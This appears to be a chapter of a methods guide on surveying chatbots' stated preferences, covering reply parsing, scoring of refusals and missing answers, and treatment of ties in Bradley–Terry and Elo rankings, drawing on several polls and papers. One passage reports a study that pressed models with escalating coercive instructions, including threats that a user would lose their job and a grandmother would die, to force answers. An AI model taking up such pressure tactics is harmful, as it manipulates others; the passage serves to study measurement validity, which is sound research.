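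Gambee converted the choices into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per option. If two tasks have ratings a and b, the probability that the model picks the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two tasks have equal ratings, the model has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If one is rated a point higher, the model has a 73% chance of choosing it, and with a three-point lead the chance is 95%. "Do nothing" is rated zero, so a positive rating means the model would usually rather do the task than do nothing.

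For all 12 tasks, the sign of the rating was the same in both formats and for both models, so the choice of format would not change the results of a survey that reports only which tasks beat "Do nothing". The sizes of the ratings differed substantially between formats, and for some tasks the two confidence intervals did not overlap. The format would therefore affect a survey that reports how strongly a model prefers a task.

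Gambee suspects that free writing gave the models more room to reason before choosing, but his experiment can't confirm this because the two versions also differed in other ways. Models that wrote freely could decline both tasks, and often did when both were unpleasant, which left fewer choices for estimating the ratings of unpleasant tasks. GPT-4.1 nano may also have misread some replies. A cleaner test would give the structured version a "neither" option and a field for reasoning before the choice.

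Gambee also offered the models sequences of two tasks. The rating of a sequence correlated with the sum of its two tasks' ratings, which suggests some consistency. But Haiku rated many single tasks above doing nothing, and sequences of those same tasks below it. Gambee ran this part only with structured output, so the result might not appear when the model can write freely.

Molfese and colleagues describe a related trade-off in tests with right answers, where a strict format makes the answer easier to extract but free text can improve the reasoning. For imitating human survey answers, Kreutner and colleagues recommend trying restricted formats first because they matched people better and used fewer resources than free replies sorted afterwards. Neither finding settles which format suits a preference question, which has no right answer or human answer to compare with the chatbot's. A small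 pilot in both formats shows whether the choice matters for a particular question.

### Checking the parser

A survey can let the chatbot reply freely and use a second model to record its answer, as in Huang's study of moral decisions. The two families of recording models in that study nearly always agreed, but two models can misread a reply in the same way. The second model should receive the question, the options and the reply, with instructions to report the answer given in the reply.

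The second model also needs a way to record that a reply contains no answer. QSTN lets the surveyor add a "no answer" label, but it is off by default, and the software normally restricts the model to the listed options. A surveyor who keeps the default may end up with every vague reply recorded as a choice.

Whatever the parser, a person should read a sample of the replies and compare them with the recorded answers. If 59 randomly chosen replies were all recorded correctly, the calculation used earlier for identical answers puts the error rate below 5%. The sample should include replies from each model, because parsers handle some models much worse than others. In a poll of 39 votes, someone can read every reply.

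A larger hand-checked sample can also correct the total. Suppose it shows that the parser records 10% of blue replies as red and 2% of red replies as blue, and that the parser's count is exactly 50% blue. If p is the true share of blue, then:

0.90p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.50

This gives p = 0.48 / 0.88, or about 54.5%. The two error rates are estimates, so the corrected figure has a wider margin of error than the original count. Fixing the parser, when possible, is usually better.

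Both the correction and the fix require the original replies. Hung kept all 11,528, so he could test another way of reading the truncated ones without asking the models again. Alonso stored the raw text next to each parsing decision, and QSTN keeps the source reply beside the second model's reading. If a spreadsheet contains only "Blue Seven", a reader can't tell whether a line break was lost, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone checks.

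## Scoring refusals and missing answers

A reply may contain no choice, even when the parser reads it correctly. How the surveyor scores such replies can change which option wins.

### Kinds of non-answer

A model that flatly refuses to name a favourite may have no leaning towards any option. Or its developer may have trained it to deny having preferences or to avoid certain topics, and it might consistently pick one option if it did choose. The refusal alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

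Other replies open with a disclaimer and then choose. For example, a model may say it doesn't really have favourites but would go for the octopus. A parser that searches for "I don't have" will record this as a refusal, while one that searches for animals will miss the disclaimer. "It depends" often means the question is too broad. A model that won't name the best AI in general may name one for writing code.

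Some replies never arrive because a server fails or the model runs out of time. These failures are not evidence of what the model prefers, but like length limits, they may affect some models more than others. A reply that the parser can't read may still contain a clear choice, so a person should check it before classifying it.

### Thirty-four replies about the best AI

Opper's *Which AI do you like best?* is an open-answer poll of 35 models, but Opper published only 34 replies and doesn't explain the missing one. In the summary, which another model wrote, 23 of the 34 models "claim they cannot have favorites", while a minority named GPT-4 or themselves.

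Each reply starts with a one-sentence answer and then gives reasons. Sorting the replies mainly by that sentence produces four groups.

| Type of reply | Replies | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Names one AI | 11 | GPT-4 (4), ChatGPT (2), Grok (2), Claude (2), Perplexity (1) |
| Denies having preferences and picks nothing | 16 | Includes GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Says that it depends, or picks different AIs for different tasks | 4 | GPT-5, Sonar Reasoning Pro, Mistral Large, Claude Opus 4 |
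| Describes a kind of AI | 3 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The last three rows total 23 replies, which matches the summary, but only 20 of them deny having preferences or feelings. The exceptions are Mistral Large, one of the two entries for Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 Mini, which explains what its preference is based on. The summary also cites GPT-5 as an example of neutrality, but GPT-5 said that it has no preferences and then picked GPT-4-class models for general work and Claude-class models for long, nuanced reasoning.

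A few replies could go in a different row. Gemini 3 Flash said that it most appreciates the diversity of AI models, which is counted here as a refusal. Claude Opus 4's statement that it has no single favourite is counted as "it depends", but it could also count as a refusal. Moving either reply would change the number of refusals by only one.

The treatment of the 23 replies matters much more.

| Rule | Result | Possible headline |
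|---|---|---|
| Count a refusal as an answer | No preference 16 of 34 (47%), GPT-4 4 of 34 (12%) | "AI models' top answer is that they have no favourite" |
| Drop every reply that doesn't name one AI | GPT-4 4 of 11 (36%) | "GPT-4 is AI's favourite AI" |
| Report refusals separately | 11 named one AI, 16 refused, 7 gave a conditional or general answer | "A third of AI models name a favourite, most often GPT-4" |

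Under the first rule, "no preference" gets the most votes but not a majority. The summary's broader grouping raises its share to 68%, just enough for what Opper calls a supermajority. Under the second rule, GPT-4 wins with four votes. If the surveyor also combines GPT-4 and ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both, OpenAI gets a majority, with 6 of the 11 votes. Reporting the refusals separately lets readers work out the other results.

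The list also contains two conflicting entries for Claude Sonnet 4: a denial of having preferences and an answer calling Claude "particularly impressive". Opper doesn't explain whether these are two runs or two versions under the same name. If they are two runs, the same model refused once and chose the other time.

### Which answers disappear with the refusals

Dropping refusals is harmless only if the models that refuse would have chosen in the same proportions as those that answer. This is doubtful in the AI poll, because some developers' models refused far more often than others. xAI's three Grok models and the two DeepSeek models all named a favourite. They supplied 15% of the replies but have 45% of the votes once replies that name no favourite are dropped. Google's four Gemini models are excluded entirely because none of them named a favourite. Both votes for Grok came from Grok models,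 so a company gains from this rule if its models name themselves.

The rule also favours older models. Three of OpenAI's four models from before GPT-5 named a favourite, but none of its five models from GPT-5 onwards did. This may partly explain why GPT-4, released in 2023, did so well.

Refusals in *AI loves octopuses* came mainly from Claude Sonnet 4, which declined to answer most of the 113 times Harrington asked for its favourite animal. Even if it had refused every time, dropping those replies would have raised the octopus's overall share only from 37% to 39%. Dropping them could change Claude Sonnet 4's own result much more. If it refused 100 times and named the octopus in the other 13 runs, its result without the refusals would be 100% octopus, the same as for a model that named the octopus all 113 times.

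Dropping refusals can also hide a difference between models. In the Kimi K2 tests described earlier, one version given the leaked system prompt chose cats in 11 of 20 runs and made no choice in 7. Another chose cats in 14 and made no choice in 4. The share for cats is 55% and 70% with refusals included in the total, and 85% and 88% without them. With only 20 runs each, the 15-point gap could be chance, but a reader who saw only the second pair of figures wouldn't know about it.

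In December 2024, a forum user asked a range of models for their favourite colour, as a colour code of the kind web designers use. Some models occasionally refused, mostly Llama 3.1 405B and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user either left these refusals out or marked them with an "x". The published lists contain four such marks, all for Claude, so Llama's refusals don't appear at all. A blank doesn't necessarily mean a refusal, because the user didn't try every model with every prompt. Readers therefore can't calculate from these lists how often either model refused.

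Refusal can depend on the model, the topic, the language and the amount of background. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine models to vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, using four languages and three levels of detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions when it received a short summary in German, but 13% when it received the full official text. Grok 4.20, by contrast, refused more often in German and French when it received more text.

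If a surveyor drops the refusals from data like these, each model's score is based on a different set of questions. Gemini's result for the short German summaries would come from about one referendum, which is why Barmettler excluded it from the main analysis.

Another option is to replace a missing answer with a neutral score. Barmettler did this in a separate questionnaire, where answers ran from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes" and unreadable replies received 50. This makes a refusal look like a moderate opinion. A model that answers "yes" to half the questions and refuses the rest would average 75, as if it mildly agreed with everything. Barmettler limited the problem by excluding four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, and checked that the models' overall position held with other replacement scores.

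### How much the missing votes could change

In the 50-model button poll with Tim Urban's text, 20 models pressed blue, 19 pressed red and 11 have no recorded vote. Opper doesn't name the 11 or explain why their votes are missing. They may have refused to answer a question about life and death, but there could be other reasons.

Opper's *Roundtable*, a guide for programmers, describes several ways a reply can go missing. The model can exceed the time limit, which is two minutes by default, including any retries. The provider can also return an error, or the reply can fail to fit the required format, and the results record these two in separate fields. Opper runs the public site on the same engine, so any of the three could have happened in the poll. A model that declined to press either button might also have failed the format check, so some of the 11 may be refusals.

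The surveyor can still calculate the lowest and highest shares that the missing votes allow:

- Lowest share for blue: 20 / 50 = 40%
- Highest share for blue: (20 + 11) / 50 = 62%

Red's share of the 50 models could range from 38% to 60%, depending on how the 11 missing models would have voted. Opper labels the result a majority for blue because blue received 20 of the 39 recorded votes, but that is only 40% of the 50 models. If all 11 missing models had pressed a button, blue would have needed at least six of them to win, since five would have produced a tie at 25 each.

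These bounds require no assumption about why the votes are missing. But they don't account for variation between runs, so a repeat of the poll could fall outside them.

The same method helps when comparing models with people. In YouGov's survey, 64% of Americans chose blue and 17% weren't sure, which puts the human share between 64% and 81%. Even if all 11 missing models had pressed blue, the panel's share would have been two points below the lowest human figure. YouGov asked only 562 people, so that difference is too small to show that this panel leans less towards blue than Americans do.

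Bounds can sometimes settle a question even when many answers are missing. In Barmettler's referendum test, Mistral Large voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh. But it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on only about 28 answers. If every refusal had been a no, the yes share would have been about 48%, and if every refusal had been a yes, about 90%. Even 48% is far above 17%, so the refusals can't account for the whole difference.

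The width of the range equals the share of missing answers, so the method becomes less useful as more answers go missing. In the AI poll, GPT-4's share would be anywhere from 12% to 79% if all 23 models that didn't name a favourite were treated as missing. Treating them that way is also questionable because, unlike a lost reply, a statement of no favourite is a known answer. Bounds therefore suit technical failures better than refusals.

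### Pressing for an answer

A surveyor can respond to a refusal by asking again. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, Schwitzgebel followed some replies with "If you had to choose?" and counted the answers. Gemini chose the octopus seven times, two of them only after this prompt. If he had scored those two as refusals, the octopus would have been the choice in 88% of the 40 chats instead of 93%.

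The follow-up mattered more when he began by asking for a second-favourite animal. In all three of its chats, Claude named one only after the follow-up, choosing the octopus twice and crows once.

Pressing a chatbot for an answer after it refuses can reveal a regular pattern that the refusal would hide. Harrington began his survey because several chatbots kept naming the octopus, even after they had explained that AIs don't have preferences. A tally that recorded only the explanation would not have shown this pattern.

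Survey researchers had a similar debate about people. Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2002 that offering a "no opinion" option didn't make the remaining answers more reliable. People were more likely to choose it late in a questionnaire or if they had less education, which suggested that some chose it to save effort rather than because they had no view. This is a reason to leave the option out of surveys of people, but a weaker reason to leave it out for chatbots, because a model in a new conversation isn't tired and its refusal may be much longer than an answer would have been.

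Pressing a model for an answer may create the preference the question is supposed to reveal. John Baez, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, described a chat in which Claude Opus 4.5 said it wasn't sure it had favourites but mentioned octopuses. When he asked what its favourite would be if octopuses came second, it chose crows, then added that it had made up the ranking during the conversation. Models often describe their own behaviour inaccurately, so this remark is weak evidence by itself, but it fits Schwitzgebel's finding that the favourite changed when he asked for the second favourite first.

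Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument against forcing an answer in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They argued that a side a model takes only under pressure is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models had instructed the models to pick an option.

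Röttger and colleagues gave ten models a set of answer options for each statement but didn't tell them they had to choose one. Zephyr 7B and four GPT models gave only one valid answer between them in 310 attempts. A version of Mistral 7B gave the most, with valid answers to 76% of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. The model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion in 95 of them and presented arguments for both sides in 63, but refused to answer in only 6. Scoring every invalid reply as a refusal would have hidden most of what the models wrote.

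They also tried four increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models hardly ever complied. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the instructions included threats. Stronger instructions can therefore change which models remain in the results.

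Röttger and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about the statements in formats such as a blog post. On roughly a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. No statement showed the opposite change. Because the instructions in both formats told the models to take a side, the result is strong evidence that the format matters, but not that pressing a reluctant model to answer reverses its view. These models are also several generations old, so their refusal rates aren't reliable estimates for current chatbots.

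Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested the effect of pressure to choose more directly. They had ten newer open models make choices involving gender, with and without a third option, "Prefer not to answer". For each model, they measured the gap between the shares of the two original options, ignoring abstentions. They concluded that the third option had only a marginal effect, so the choices models made when they could abstain closely resembled their forced ones.

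Their own figures are more mixed. The gap changed by at least five percentage points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test. These included 15 of the 20 combinations on the two tests where the models abstained most, usually more than 80% of the time, and 8 of the 30 on the other three tests. In a test about which group should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B abstained 92% of the time when given the option, and its gap shrank from 77 points to 33.

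Forced choices thus seem reasonably informative about models that seldom abstain, but much less so about models that usually do. Some of the larger changes may be noise, because frequent abstention leaves few choices to compare. The abstention option was always listed last, so position bias may also have affected how often the models chose it.

Other research on the effect of forcing a choice is also mixed. *GYROval* describes one study in which models' choices looked almost random after corrections for order and labels, and another in which answers were fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. It also quotes a warning from survey methodology that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

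*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent way to compare many models, but describes its findings as positions on that test, not as unconstrained political reasoning. An informal survey can do the same. "When told to choose, the model names the octopus" is an accurate report, whereas "the model's favourite animal is the octopus" leaves out the model's statement that it has no favourite.

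A surveyor can also word the prompt to prevent refusals, as the colour survey did. Several of its prompts told the models to begin with a colour code so that they would commit to an answer. A model that has to give a colour first can't open with a disclaimer, and the rest of its reply will probably explain its choice. This produces a tidy list of colours but no record of which models would have declined. A follow-up question at least preserves the first reply.

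### A rule to write down before the first run

The three headlines from the AI poll show how much freedom a surveyor has after reading the replies. A rule written beforehand removes most of it. For a survey with several runs per model, it could be:

1. Label every run as a choice, a disclaimer followed by a choice, a conditional or general answer, a refusal, a technical failure or an unreadable reply.
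2. Count a disclaimer followed by one choice as that choice, and report how many choices came with a disclaimer.
3. Repeat a technical failure up to twice, for every model alike. Never repeat a refusal in the hope of a different reply.
4. Calculate the main result from all readable replies, including refusals. Give the result among actual choices as a second figure, with the number of choices beside it.
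5. Publish the refusal rate for each model and question. If a model chooses in fewer than half of its runs, report that it usually declines instead of naming its favourite.
6. If the survey presses for answers, put the same follow-up question once to every run that ended without a choice, and publish those answers in a separate column.
7. Treat technical failures and unreadable replies as missing, and declare a winner only if its lead is larger than the number of missing answers.

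Other cut-offs in steps 3 and 5 would be equally defensible, as long as the surveyor chooses them before seeing the data. Under the rule in the last step, the button poll has no winner, because blue led by one vote and 11 answers were missing. In the AI poll, "no preference" wins, because it led GPT-4 by 12 replies and only one was missing.

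## Scoring ties and indifference

One of the four-model button polls ended with two votes for each colour. Opper headed the result "Majority — blue button (2/4 votes)", although the site defines a majority as more than half and the summary on the same page describes the vote as deadlocked. Opper doesn't explain the heading. Perhaps the program picks the option with the most votes and, in a tie, returns whichever it counted first. That would fit the order of replies on the page, where the first was a vote for blue.

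The same fault could affect other figures. Opper lists 3,309 sessions as majorities, about 10% of those completed. If it counts even splits as majorities there too, some of those sessions were ties, and the site's win rates credit the two models that pressed blue in this poll with a win.

### Four results that look like 50–50

A tie is a result in which neither option wins. At least four patterns of replies can produce one.

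| Kind of tie | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Even split over runs | One model varies between runs, whatever the order | Blue in 5 of 10 runs when listed first and 5 of 10 when listed second |
| Position flip | One model changes its answer when the options swap places | Always the first button |
| Declared tie | A model says that the options are equal | "Both are equally good" |
| Split panel | Different models give different answers | Two models press blue and two press red |

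If a declared tie counts as half a vote for each side, all four can appear as 50–50 in a pooled total, but they support very different claims. The Roundtable's 2–2 result came from a split panel. Claude Opus 4.7 pressed blue and Gemini 3.1 Pro pressed red in all six polls with this wording, so the headline "AI can't decide" would be wrong about both models.

An even split over runs doesn't have to mean indifference either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained inconsistent choices better than one ranking with random noise. A model might reason like an altruist in half of its runs and like a game theorist in the other half, and give a definite answer every time. GPT-5.5, which pressed blue twice and red four times, could be an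 example. In the 2–2 poll it argued that only blue contributes to everyone surviving, which doesn't sound indifferent, but six replies are too few to tell.

Position flips are more likely to reflect indifference, according to *Utility Engineering*. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite in a pair, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome had that letter, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging the answers from both orders scores such a flip as 50–50, and this made the fitted preferences much better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. That supports scoring flips as 50–50, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent, because a model that couldn't compare the two outcomes, or ignored them, would also flip.

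Offering a model the same option twice shows how it handles a guaranteed tie. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) did this with identical investment portfolios. On a scale where higher scores mean more even treatment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, Qwen 3 14B 0.001 and Gemma 4 0.000. All but one of the open-weight models leaned towards the first portfolio. Because the portfolios were identical, always choosing the same position is a reasonable answer. It also fits the idea that a model is indifferent when its choice flips with the order of the options.

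### Ten comparisons, three scores

Suppose a surveyor compares options A and B ten times. A wins three times, B wins once and six comparisons are ties. To turn results like these into a ranking, many surveys use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength λ:

P(A beats B) = λA / (λA + λB)

This is the formula from Gambee's task ratings in another form, with λ equal to e raised to the rating. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. With only one pair, the fitted probability is A's share of the wins. With more options, the odds multiply. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, the model predicts that A beats C by 6 to 1. It can therefore rank options that were never compared directly, but it can't represent a chatbot that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

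Surveys often convert the strengths to Elo points, the scale used in chess, where A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(λA / λB).

The formula can't represent ties, because the two options' chances of winning add up to 100%. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes it as a poor fit for data with many ties for this reason. The surveyor has to decide how to handle the six ties before fitting the formula.

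| Treatment of ties | Result | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | A wins 3 of 4, or 75% | About 191 |
| Give each side half a win | A scores 6 of 10, or 60% | About 70 |
| Report three categories | A 30%, B 10%, tie 60% | None |

Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot replies, uses a version of the half-win rule. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), it counts a tie as one win and one loss, and counts a decisive vote twice. The example then becomes 12 to 8, which is again 60%. There are still only ten comparisons, so a margin of error calculated from 20 would be too narrow.

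*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses models to judge solutions, picks a winner at random when the two orders disagree. On average this gives the same result as awarding half a win each, but it adds noise. If all six ties in the example came from such disagreements, B would finish ahead of A 11% of the time and level with it 23% of the time.

Both percentages are correct. The 75% is A's share of the trials in which the model made a choice, and the 60% is its share of all trials. Neither is strong evidence that the model prefers A, since four tosses of a fair coin split 3–1 or more unevenly 62.5% of the time.

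*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates that a survey needs about 2.63/δ² decisive choices, where δ is the true share's distance from 50%, for a 90% chance of detecting a real lead at the usual 5% threshold. A true share of 75% requires 42 decisive choices, or about 105 comparisons if six in ten are ties. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the share to 60% but also requires about 105 comparisons. Entering 60% in the formula gives 263, which is too high because the formula assumes that every vote is a full win or loss, and half wins vary less.

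How ties are scored can also change the order of a ranking. Suppose another option, C, meets B ten times, winning seven and losing three. If the surveyor drops ties, A leads B by 191 points and C leads B by 147, so A ranks above C. If each tie counts as half a win, A's lead falls to 70 and C moves ahead. The order changes because A wins a larger share of its decisive comparisons with B, while C wins a larger share of all its comparisons with B.

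### Models that estimate a tie rate

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two extensions of Bradley–Terry that give ties their own probability. Each adds a parameter, ν, that controls how common ties are.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive a difference below some threshold and then declares a tie:

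P(A beats B) = λA / (λA + νλB)

The Davidson model, from 1970, keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins equal to the ratio of their strengths:

P(A beats B) = λA / (λA + λB + 2ν√(λAλB))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λAλB) / (λA + λB + 2ν√(λAλB))

In the Rao–Kupper model, the probability of a tie is 1 minus the probability that A or B wins. This model reduces to Bradley–Terry when ν is 1, and the Davidson model does so when ν is 0.

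Both models can reproduce the example's 30%, 10% and 60% exactly, but they give A different leads. Davidson gives strengths of 3 to 1 with ν at about 1.73, and a lead of 191 points. Rao–Kupper gives 1.96 to 1 with ν at about 4.58, and a lead of 117. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains the difference. Davidson separates who wins a decisive comparison from whether there is a tie, while Rao–Kupper's threshold affects both. A lead of 117 points in one survey and 191 in another may therefore reflect the same split of replies.

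Neither model adds anything to the three percentages for a single pair, but both become useful when many pairs share one tie rate. If the surveyor fits the Davidson model to A's and C's results against B together, A leads B by about 104 points and C leads B by about 220. C ranks above A, as it did when ties counted as half wins, because under the model A's six ties are evidence that A and B are close.

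A draw may not mean that two chatbots are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of votes on chatbot replies, in which 30% to 40% of the comparisons were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results, including draws, by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. Draws were about 37% more likely for very easy questions and 35% more likely for highly objective ones, but hardly more likely when the chatbots had similar ratings. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found instead that ties cluster in pairs where neither side has a large lead. The findings may differ because it looked at the margin within each pair, while Tang and colleagues used overall ratings.

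Both works used people's votes on chatbots, so their findings about ties may not apply when chatbots choose between animals. A surveyor can check whether ties indicate closeness by comparing the tie rate in close pairs with the rate in lopsided ones. If the rates are similar, a model that treats ties as evidence of closeness will score options closer together than the evidence justifies.

A ranking can also look clear when the fitted strengths predict very little. On the forum LessWrong, Tim describes fitting a Bradley–Terry model to choices between 3,302 values, with an extra term for questions phrased to favour one side. On questions left out of the fit, it predicted Grok-4's choice 88.1% of the time and o4-mini's 62.4% (guessing would give 50%). The method produces a ranking for both chatbots, but o4-mini's deserves much less trust.

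### Two meanings of "tie" in one dashboard

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) built the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, which ranks people, companies and countries by how AI models choose between them. It also has boards for sports and Pokémon. The people board uses four questions, including "Who do you care about more?", and shows results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

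Each model gets every pair twice, once in each order, with its reasoning mode off. It writes a brief reason and picks A or B. The researchers drop refusals and unreadable replies, fit a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining picks and convert the estimated strengths to Elo ratings.

If a chatbot's choice changes when the order of the two options is swapped, each option gets one win in the fit. A refusal adds nothing to the fit, but the downloadable file for each pair labels both outcomes "tie".

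Suppose a person on the board meets 100 others of equal strength. The model picks this person in both orders in 15 matchups and the opponent in both orders in 5, and the file labels the other 80 "tie". If all 80 are flips, the person has 110 of 200 picks, or 55%, and a lead of about 35 points. If the model refused all 80, the person has 30 of 40 picks, or 75%, and a lead of 191 points. The "tie" label doesn't distinguish flips from refusals, but the files also list the winner under each order, so a careful reader should be able to separate them.

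The prompt has no option for "equal", so the scoring of an indifferent model depends on how it replies. If it answers "I care about both equally", the reply is dropped as a refusal, and the ratings are decided by the pairs the model was willing to judge. If it answers "A" in both orders, which *Utility Engineering* interprets as indifference, each side gains a win and the flip pulls their ratings together. Two equally indifferent models could therefore produce rankings with different spreads. Counting a refusal as half a win for each side would remove that difference, but it would also treat a model that objects to the question as one that considers the two people equal.

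With one run per order, a "tie" can also happen by chance. If a model picks one person 60% of the time regardless of order, and its runs vary independently, its two picks will disagree 48% of the time. This mostly averages out in ratings based on thousands of pairs, but for a single pair, such as two politicians in a screenshot, the label is not very informative until someone repeats each order perhaps ten times.

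### When models can answer "equal" or "it depends"

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models don't have to choose a side. It compared what 24 models say they prefer (their stated preferences) with what their choices in concrete situations imply they prefer (their revealed preferences).

To measure stated preferences, the researchers had the models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. Each ordered pair appeared in five wordings. In the forced version, a model had to choose one value. In the expanded version, it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The researchers ranked the values by their share of wins.

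To measure revealed preferences, the researchers gave the models 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions, including one about an AI monitoring a clinical trial. Another model had labelled the values behind each action, so each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. The researchers used these results to calculate Elo ratings, which gave a second ranking from 1 to 16. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones.

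When the models could give a neutral answer, they often did. Between 48.2% and 100% of their replies about abstract values were neutral, depending on the model. Qwen 3 8B, for example, mostly answered "Depends".

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
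| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that neutral options filter out weak preferences and leave the strong ones, which match the models' choices better. When only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, more capable models also showed a closer match (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). When the dilemmas allowed them too, Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases. The Mistral 3 8B models gave neutral answers nearly every time, which left too few choices for a stable ranking. Under those conditions, a correlation near zero may only reflect how few choices a model made, so it doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values.

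These results depend on leaving neutral replies out of both rankings. Mahajan and colleagues exclude them because they would create widespread ties, and acknowledge that this affects the results. The design gives 240 ordered pairs in five wordings, or 1,200 stated comparisons per model. If 48.2% of replies are neutral, about 620 choices remain, which is plenty for a ranking. At 99%, only 12 remain, fewer than the minimum of 15 needed to connect 16 values in one ranking. Mahajan and colleagues left models above 99% out of the correlations, but a model at 95% would still have only 60 choices spread over 120 pairs of values.

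Leaving out neutral replies also changes what the ranking describes. In the earlier example, it turned 30% against 10% into 75% against 25%. A rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is good evidence that Llama's willing choices between values are more informative than its forced ones, but not that Llama has a firm order for all 16. If most values tie, a ranking with many ties is accurate. The paper recommends that future work model neutral answers instead of discarding them.

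A survey should also score the two neutral answers differently. "Equal Preference" is a declared tie, so it can fairly count as half a win for each side. "Depends" means the winner changes with the situation, which is a sensible answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness. Scoring it as half a win would record a conditional preference as indifference. A survey should report the two answers separately and vary where they appear in the list. In *Mind the Gap* they were always the last two options, so position bias may have raised or lowered how often models chose them.

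### Improving one option slightly

A model that neither picks a side nor calls the options equal may be unable to compare them. Philosophers test for this with the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, so if it doesn't, they weren't equal.

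A surveyor can try this on a chatbot that shows no clear preference between a weekend in the mountains and a weekend by the sea:

1. Offer the mountain weekend with free breakfast against the same weekend without it, in both orders. If breakfast doesn't win clearly, the model doesn't treat it as an improvement, and the test needs a different one.
2. Offer the mountains with breakfast against the sea without it.
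3. Offer the sea with breakfast against the mountains without it.

If the model is indifferent, breakfast should determine its choice in steps 2 and 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the two plain weekends have equal strength, the mountains with breakfast should beat the sea as often as they beat the mountains without breakfast. If the rates are 52% and 95%, a single strength score per option can't explain them.

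Such a gap still doesn't prove that the model can't compare the weekends. Any uncertainty about mountains cancels out when it compares two mountain weekends that differ only in breakfast, but when it compares one of them with the sea, that uncertainty remains and can outweigh a small improvement. Some philosophers raise a similar objection to Raz's example, arguing that one career may be better even if we can't know that it is. Others argue that "better" is vague in such cases, or that the careers are comparable in a fourth way, which Ruth Chang calls being "on a par". Tallies of choices can't show which explanation is right, since a small improvement could make no difference under any of them.

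*Utility Engineering* uses a coarse version of the test in its car and cash example. At $3,000, GPT-4o's choice flipped with the order of the options, and the researchers then changed the sum to $1,000 and $10,000. A smaller change, to $3,100, would show more. If GPT-4o then took the money in both orders, it was close to indifferent at $3,000. If it kept answering "A" in both orders up to $6,000, exact indifference couldn't explain those answers.

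In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a much larger experiment with gradual improvements. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order. One set ran from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of a person's life. As the outcome improves, a model should never choose it less often.

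The MINT Lab reports that models ordered two versions of the same outcome correctly 97.3% of the time. But when models compared increasingly better versions of an outcome with a fixed alternative, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences showed no drop in the likelihood of choosing that outcome. GLM-4.5, for example, became less likely to choose human happiness over saving one alligator from death at two of the six improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%. Letting GPT-5.4 Nano reason before answering raised its score from 25.3% to 58.2%.

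The measure is strict, because a dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, but it is lenient towards a model that always picks the first option, which passes by choosing every version exactly half the time. To find out whether a model is indifferent, a surveyor has to look at the shape of each sequence. A jump from 50% to nearly 100% after one small improvement suggests that the options were equal, while a long flat stretch at 50% suggests that the model can't or doesn't compare them.

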